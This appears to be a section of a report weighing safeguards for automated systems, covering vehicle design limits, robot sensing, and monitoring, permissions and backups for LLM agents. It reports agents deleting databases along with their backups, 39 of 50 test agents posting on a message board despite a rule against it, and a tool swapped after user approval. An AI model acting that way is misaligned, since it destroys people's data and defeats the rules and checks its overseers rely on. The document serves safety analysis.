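The closest equivalent to an interlock in a vehicle is software that prevents the automated system from switching on outside its operational design domain. Such a limit could have kept Autopilot off on the two Florida highways where Teslas drove into crossing trucks. Road type is one of the easier preconditions to test because the car can check it against a map before the system starts.

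When the system refuses to start, however, the driver takes over and may crash as well. The benefit of limiting where the system runs is therefore the crash rate with the system on minus the crash rate of people driving themselves on the same roads. Supporters of strict limits would need to show that the first rate is higher. To support its position that the driver decides where to use the system, Tesla would need evidence that drivers choose suitable roads or supervise well on unsuitable ones.

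With no driver on board, the trade-off is between safety and service. When Waymo took its cars off freeways, it prevented them from entering closed freeway lanes, but it also gave up every freeway trip that would have gone well. Excluding only construction zones would preserve far more trips, but it would depend on the car recognising a construction zone, which the software failed to do in some of the incidents. Broad limits are easier to enforce but rule out more safe trips, which is probably why a company would use them as a temporary measure.

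### Conditions that change after the start

Because a lapsed condition was true at the start, catching it means repeating the check while the action runs.

OSHA describes robots whose sensors continually test the precondition that nobody is within reach. A gate interlock tests the same precondition, but not continually. With speed and separation monitoring, the sensors track people near the robot, which slows as someone approaches, stops before contact and resumes only when everyone has left. In a monitored stop, the motors keep their power so that work can restart quickly, but any movement by the robot triggers an immediate shutdown.

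How often to repeat a check depends on how quickly harm follows. Suppose the condition can lapse at any moment, harm follows d seconds later, stopping takes s seconds, and the system checks every T seconds. As long as d is at least s, the chance of stopping in time is:

```
chance = (d - s) / T, up to a maximum of 1
```

If harm occurs 4 seconds after a failure and stopping the robot takes 1 second, a check every 10 seconds prevents 30% of such harms, and a check every 3 seconds prevents them all. If stopping takes longer than 4 seconds, checking can't prevent the harm, and the robot has to move more slowly or keep further away.

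LLM agents need repeated checks too. In one of Wang and colleagues' replications, a tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval depended only on the tool's name, but in none of 16 when software compared the tool's description with the approved version at every call. This was a lapsed condition if the whole session counts as one action, or a precondition failure that a single early approval couldn't catch if each call counts separately.

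Repeating a check is useless if nothing can interrupt the action. A single command that takes an hour to erase an archive may have no safe stopping point, but erasing it in batches allows a safe stop after each batch.

### Watching the action as it runs

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* makes the broadest case for run-time monitoring. The paper, whose contributors include academics and staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, calls for automated systems that track an agent's behaviour, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or call a person. It argues that the need for monitoring grows with how serious the consequences could be, how hard they would be to reverse, and how much freedom the agent has to choose its tools and remember earlier work.

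Monitoring can stop execution failures and lapsed conditions, and it can also reveal patterns that no single action shows. For example, when one Claude agent hands work to another, Anthropic's automated check reviews the second agent's whole history before the results go back to the first, in case something the second agent read while working misled it.

But monitoring can be least useful when actions are fast and irreversible, two conditions that make oversight most necessary. An agent can send a payment or delete a record almost instantly, and a monitor that detects this afterwards can only report the loss. Such actions have to be checked before they happen. Partnership on AI accepts this, since it recommends controls before actions, during them and across several steps. It argues only that checks at the start aren't enough, which is much easier to defend than a claim that monitoring should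 replace them.

The paper also acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm people with alarms. Human monitors can stop paying attention, just as approvers can. In Tempe, the safety operator was looking at her phone. To justify the cost, supporters of monitoring would need to measure how often monitors stop harm in time, how many harmless actions they interrupt, and how much of the harm they stop would have got past a start check.

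### Narrow permissions, backups and undo

Some safeguards work even when no one knows which kind of failure is happening. An agent whose credentials don't allow deletion can't delete a database, whether it chose the wrong target or garbled a correct command. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the credentials for live systems in an account the agent can't use. This would most directly address wrong targets and unchecked authority, which account for 44 of the 72 real-world incidents.

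Removing an agent's access to a service can also be more reliable than forbidding the agent to use it. In their reconstruction of the Hugging Face incident, the researchers added a rule against messaging other workers. Of 50 agents that couldn't finish their tasks, 39 posted on the shared message board anyway. The researchers concluded that builders should keep shared services out of such test environments.

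An agent with too few permissions can't do its job, so someone will be tempted to give it more than it needs. The login token used in the PocketOS deletion allowed far more than its owners realised. Supporters of narrow permissions would need to show how many legitimate tasks fail under them. Researchers could measure this in the same way as the tasks lost to confirmation requirements.

Backups can reverse data loss after it happens, and they would help equally with precondition failures, execution failures, lapsed conditions and external causes. Data loss was the main harm in 32 of the 72 incidents, or 44%. If 44 of the 100 invented harms were data losses and backups fully restored 80% of them (the 80% is a guess), the organisation would recover from 35, as many as the start check prevented.

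A backup has to be stored somewhere the agent can't reach. In the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents, the same action removed both the live data and the backups kept with it. Even a good backup lacks any work done after it was made, and restoring it takes time.

Undo can also reduce the need for start checks. Anthropic's automated approval system lets Claude edit files within a project without a check, because version control, which records earlier versions, lets people review the edits later. The system can then focus its checks on actions that are hard to reverse. But backups can't reverse a password disclosure or a hand injury. For robots, the nearest equivalent to undo is limiting the harm, for example by capping a robot's force so that contact doesn't injure anyone.

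### What each side would need to show

Most people in these disputes favour one safeguard for a particular kind of action, and each lacks a different piece of evidence. Few defend the simple argument without qualification.

| Position | Who holds it | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Software should check an agent's commands before they run | Anthropic; Adversa AI | Catch rates that outsiders measure on real incidents, including those with a false fact rather than a missing permission |
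| A person should approve destructive commands and payments | Wang and colleagues; Anthropic, for high-stakes changes to live systems | Catch rates for people protecting their own systems who see few prompts |
| Agents need monitoring while they act | Partnership on AI | The share of harm stopped in time, and the cost of false alarms |
| Automated controls should count as an alternative to a physical lock | ASSP; Peters | Equal or lower injury rates for the same jobs |
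| Computerised controls need caution | Abrams | Injuries that a physical lock would have prevented and the controls did not |

Researchers could compare these safeguards directly for agents by rerunning the set of replications, which costs between $0.54 and $47 for one model. They could give each safeguard the same budget and count the harms it prevents and the tasks it blocks. They would need real people as approvers. They would also have to add cases in which an agent starts properly and then acts badly, because the existing set is weighted towards precondition failures.
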